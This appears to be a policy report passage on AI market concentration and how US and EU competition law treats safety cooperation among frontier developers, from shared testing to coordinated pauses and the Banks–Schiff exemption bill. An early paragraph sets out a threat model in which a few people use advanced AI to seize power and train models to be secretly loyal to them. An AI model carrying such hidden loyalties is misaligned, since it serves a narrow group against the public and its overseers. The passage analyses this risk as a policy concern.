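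The first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, had a separate section on the risks of market concentration and single points of failure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has no such section because its editors narrowed its scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The omission is therefore not evidence that the danger has fallen.

The most serious objection to concentration, ahead of price and reliability, is that it could help a few people seize power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that anyone who seizes power today needs many people to cooperate, including soldiers and officials who may refuse. Advanced AI could do much of their work, so a few people with sole control of the strongest systems could act without persuading anyone else. They could also train models to be secretly loyal to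 them. Rivals with comparable models could notice and resist, and could test the leader's systems for hidden loyalties. A monopoly removes that check when society would need it most. The company's own safety work would not help if it made the AI reliably obey the people seizing power.

People who expect the main danger to be an accident caused by haste have good reason to prefer fewer developers, while those who expect it to be deliberate misuse of a system that works perfectly have good reason to prefer more. Both groups can accept that the other danger is real, and no data yet show which danger is more likely.

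However, much of the benefit of having fewer racers comes from their ability to agree on pace and precautions, which developers could in principle do without merging. One participant in the expert survey proposed that they form a mutual, an insurance company owned by its policyholders. Through it they could inspect one another, set minimum standards and pay for joint safety research. In the example above, five developers contributing 12 each could buy the precaution that costs 60, and customers would still have five models to choose from. The arrangement would fail if one of the five refused to join and raced ahead. A merger can bind its members more firmly, but it is hard to undo if the combined company abuses its position.

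Another compromise may be possible because developers can use compute they don't own. If a handful of companies own most of the chips, they could require every tenant to pass the same safety tests, while many developers continued to build models and check one another's work. The owners would have to hold their own AI businesses to the same tests, and tenants would need leases that an owner could end only if the tenant failed them.

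## What competition law allows

A company that rents out chips can decide by itself to refuse developers that fail a safety test. But if Google, Amazon and Microsoft agreed to refuse the same developers, they might break American competition law, because a court could call the agreement a boycott. Courts are much more suspicious of agreements between competitors than of identical decisions that competitors make separately. This is a problem for safety cooperation, which often works only if each developer knows that the others are bound too.

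### How American courts sort agreements

The main rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so courts forbid only unreasonable restraints. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output are usually illegal per se, which means courts will not consider the companies' reasons. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm to it.

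*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) applies these rules to AI developers. If two developers agreed on a minimum price for their safest models so that they could fund more safety research, they would be breaking the law even if they spent all the extra money on safety.

Specialisation can also be illegal if it amounts to dividing a market. In the opening example, developer B gave up building its own capability and sold safety work to A. B is free to decide that on its own, but if A also made B promise to stay out of A's market, a court could rule the deal illegal without considering whether it improved safety. A deal that gave technology to a lagging developer in return for its agreement to stop competing would run a similar risk.

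The Justice Department and the FTC can sue over illegal agreements, and the Justice Department can also bring criminal charges. State attorneys general and private parties can sue too, and private parties can recover three times their loss. Federal officials who approve of a safety agreement cannot prevent states or private parties from suing over it.

### From compute leases to agreements to slow down

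The table gives the probable treatment of each kind of exchange. These are predictions from cases about other industries.

| Exchange | Probable treatment | What would make it riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Compute lease | Rule of reason, usually lawful | A promise not to supply the tenant's rivals |
| Mutual testing | Rule of reason, probably lawful | Testers learn a rival's launch dates or prices |
| Incident reports | Rule of reason, probably lawful | Reports include customers' details or business plans |
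| Shared safety methods | Rule of reason, probably lawful | A promise to do no more than the shared method requires, as the carmakers made |
| Joint release thresholds | Uncertain | Developers promise one another not to release a model that fails |
| Agreement to slow down | Possibly illegal per se | No outside body or objective test decides when to slow down |

Agreements on release thresholds are hard to classify because small differences in wording matter. Developers could publish a common test for dangerous abilities and each decide what to do about the result, which would look like an ordinary technical standard. If they agreed not to release any model that failed, they would be limiting output together. The law firm Holland & Knight similarly distinguishes agreeing to slow down from agreeing to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable.

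In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) calls a coordinated pause possibly the most valuable safety measure available to the industry, and the one most likely to break the law. He examines a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and the others stop similar work until suitable precautions are in place. The legal risk is low if each developer decides for itself whether to stop, because there is no agreement. It is high if the developers sign a contract to stop, and somewhat lower if each signs separately with the same auditor, who tells all of them when one model fails. Competition law does not prevent a pause that a statute requires. The commitments, inspections and penalties that would make a voluntary pause work, however, are also evidence of an agreement.

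A safety motive may not justify an agreement that restricts competition. In 1978 an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Court rejected the defence because the Sherman Act assumes that competition is beneficial, and it would not consider an argument that competition itself was dangerous. AI developers could reply that their accidents may harm millions of people who never bought anything from them. They could also cite a 1984 case about college football, in which the Court used the rule of reason because a sport cannot exist without some common rules. But the Court struck down the colleges' restrictions on televised games, so review under the rule of reason would not guarantee that the developers' agreement was upheld.

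OpenAI's charter promise to stop competing with another project and assist it raises the same problem. OpenAI is free to stop competing on its own, but it can't assist the other project without that project's consent. The two would then have an agreement under which OpenAI stops making a product.

A company may generally choose its customers unless it is using monopoly power to exclude rivals, so the objection that Project Glasswing's exclusive access may restrain trade looks fairly weak if Anthropic chose the partners itself. The objection would be much stronger if partners such as Google and Microsoft had helped decide which of their competitors to leave out.

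A limited release that several developers planned together would carry more antitrust risk than one a developer planned alone. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* explains that if three American companies have similar models and only two restrict access, a Chinese developer can train its own model on the third one's answers. All three would have to restrict access to prevent this, and a court might see their agreement to do so as an illegal limit on output. Longer government testing raises the same problem. A recent executive order asked for a voluntary 30-day review before a new frontier model's release. A developer that offered 90 days on its own could lose two months to its rivals, but if they all agreed to 90 days, they would be jointly delaying their products.

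### Where the rules stand

From 2000 to 2024, companies could consult federal guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines described "safety zones" in which antitrust agencies would normally presume a collaboration lawful. One covered companies with a combined market share of no more than 20 percent. Another covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes for it. A joint project between two of the five main American developers might have qualified for the research zone, because three other developers would have remained. A project between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have left only Meta and xAI, which is too few unless foreign developers counted.

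The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying they were out of date. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chair, voted against the withdrawal, as Felstead notes. In 2026 the two agencies opened a public inquiry into possible replacements, and several research groups asked them to cover AI safety. In September the Justice Department was considering guidance on AI safety specifically, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. Antitrust experts were still calling for such guidance in mid-November.

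The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress first passed in 1984 and extended in 1993, gives joint research some protection. Courts must apply the rule of reason to companies that make a contract for joint research. If the companies also notify the government, anyone who sues them can recover only the actual loss, so the $150 million in the earlier example would fall to $50 million. A joint safety budget, the arrangement that worked best in the model by d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, would fit the Act well. An engineer who phones a rival about a newly discovered flaw might not be covered, because there may be no contract. The Act excludes agreements to restrict the sale or distribution of a product, so it probably would not protect a pause.

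Computer security offers a precedent for the informal phone call. In April 2014 the two agencies acknowledged that lawyers' warnings had made some companies hesitant to share information about cyberattacks with competitors. They said competition law should not hinder legitimate sharing. Their statement covered technical details, such as the signs of an attack, but not prices, output or business plans. It would be a good model for guidance on AI flaws and incidents, but not on release dates.

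The statement didn't bind states or private plaintiffs, and 20 months later, in 2015, Congress passed an exemption for sharing cyber threat information. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that this law already covers some AI safety research, but recommends an explicit provision.

Developers can also ask the Justice Department for a business review of a specific plan. The department may say that it does not intend to sue, say that it will sue, or decline to answer. An answer often takes months, and a favourable one describes only the department's present intention. Felstead suggested in 2025 that frontier developers had not tried this because a refusal to answer would leave them more exposed than before.

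### The Banks–Schiff bill

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would give developers much more protection. Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, and two members of the House introduced a companion bill. The Senate bill would let companies exchange information or assistance to deal with serious AI security risks. Assistance includes staff, data and hardware, so a developer could probably lend a rival compute for a safety test. The bill would also let companies agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI to reduce those risks.

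The bill's list of risks includes theft or distillation by hostile countries, help with building weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, and people losing control of an AI system. Everyday failures, such as bad advice or insults, would not qualify.

The companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before an agreed delay, but they would not need its permission, and the public could not see the notice. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of their conduct had another purpose. That could be difficult for a leading developer, since a delay that binds its closest rivals also protects its lead. The attorney general could ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the overall danger, perhaps by letting a less careful developer get ahead.

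The bill prohibits companies from using the exemption for price-fixing, market division or boycotts, but this prohibition applies only to exchanges of information and assistance. Chip owners that jointly refused to supply a developer could therefore argue that they had merely agreed to limit its training. They would still have to prove their purpose, but it would be safer to extend the prohibition to agreed delays and limits.

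The exemption is not yet law. In June, Representative Bob Latta offered a similar one as an amendment to the annual defence bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. It is unclear whether a final version would keep it. On July 14 the Senate failed to open debate on its defence bill, and on July 22 the House passed its own, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

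*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of Congress were still pushing for changes to the year-end defence bill in early December. If the exemption does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The dispute over an exemption

Holland & Knight quotes Amodei as writing in September that some useful forms of coordination would need "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". OpenAI saw no need for a waiver in its safety talks with Anthropic and Google. The two positions may be compatible, because OpenAI was describing talks already under way, while Amodei also had in mind common limits on training compute and on using AI to improve AI, which are much closer to limits on output than safety talks are.

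Enforcers have been sceptical of an antitrust exemption. Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of a request for one and accused the companies of seeking barriers against new competitors, NDTV Profit reports. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought current law could accommodate safety work and offered to meet any developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that legitimate safety cooperation needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request "a ruse".

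Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance or faster business reviews. One pointed out that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

Ferguson's worry applies more to some agreements than to others. If the leading developers pause together, smaller ones outside the agreement gain time to catch up. If the leaders instead write a costly standard and persuade cloud companies to enforce it, they can shut smaller developers out. An exemption for sharing warnings about flaws would do little to help with either kind of agreement.

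### Whether legal doubt has stopped any exchange

The best evidence that antitrust concerns have discouraged cooperation among AI developers involves distillation. Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's director, told Congress that its members had been cautious even about discussing ways to spot distillation, and that antitrust worries had kept them from talking about countermeasures at all. Each company sees only some of the suspicious accounts and patterns of use, so they could probably detect more by combining what they know. Distillation helps foreign competitors catch up, so the companies also have a strong commercial reason to cooperate, and a lack of interest is unlikely to explain their caution.

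Meserole was asking for clearer rules when he gave this testimony, and supporters of the Banks–Schiff bill who advised its sponsors wrote the Just Security article that quotes him. The article also reports that developers' employees often mention their lawyers' concerns in private meetings, but outsiders cannot check this. Small companies may be even more cautious because they have fewer lawyers to review each exchange.

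The evidence that legal doubt has limited other exchanges is weaker. Felstead suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have tested only each other's released models in 2025 because they feared regulators, but the two companies may equally have wanted to hide their next products from a competitor. Legal doubt did not stop those tests, the Forum's information-sharing agreement or the talks of September 2026. It seems to have blocked one narrow and useful exchange, but nobody has shown that it is the main reason developers do not share more of their safety research.

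If the Justice Department issued guidance declaring joint work against distillation lawful, and the Forum's members started that work within weeks, the law would probably have been the main obstacle. If the guidance changed nothing, rivalry or the fear of private lawsuits would be a better explanation.

### European Union law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition, and it lists limits on technical development as an example. Companies can defend an agreement by showing that it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition. In principle they can try this defence for any agreement, unlike under the American per se rule. It rarely succeeds for the most serious restrictions, and an agreement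 to pause development would be difficult to defend.

A 2023 regulation automatically exempts some joint research, but competitors qualify only if their combined market share is 25 percent or less. The leading AI developers would probably exceed that limit and have to justify their agreement on its own merits. The exemption also excludes most agreements to limit output.

The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks. Each of these developers therefore knows that the others must run tests too, without needing an agreement with them.
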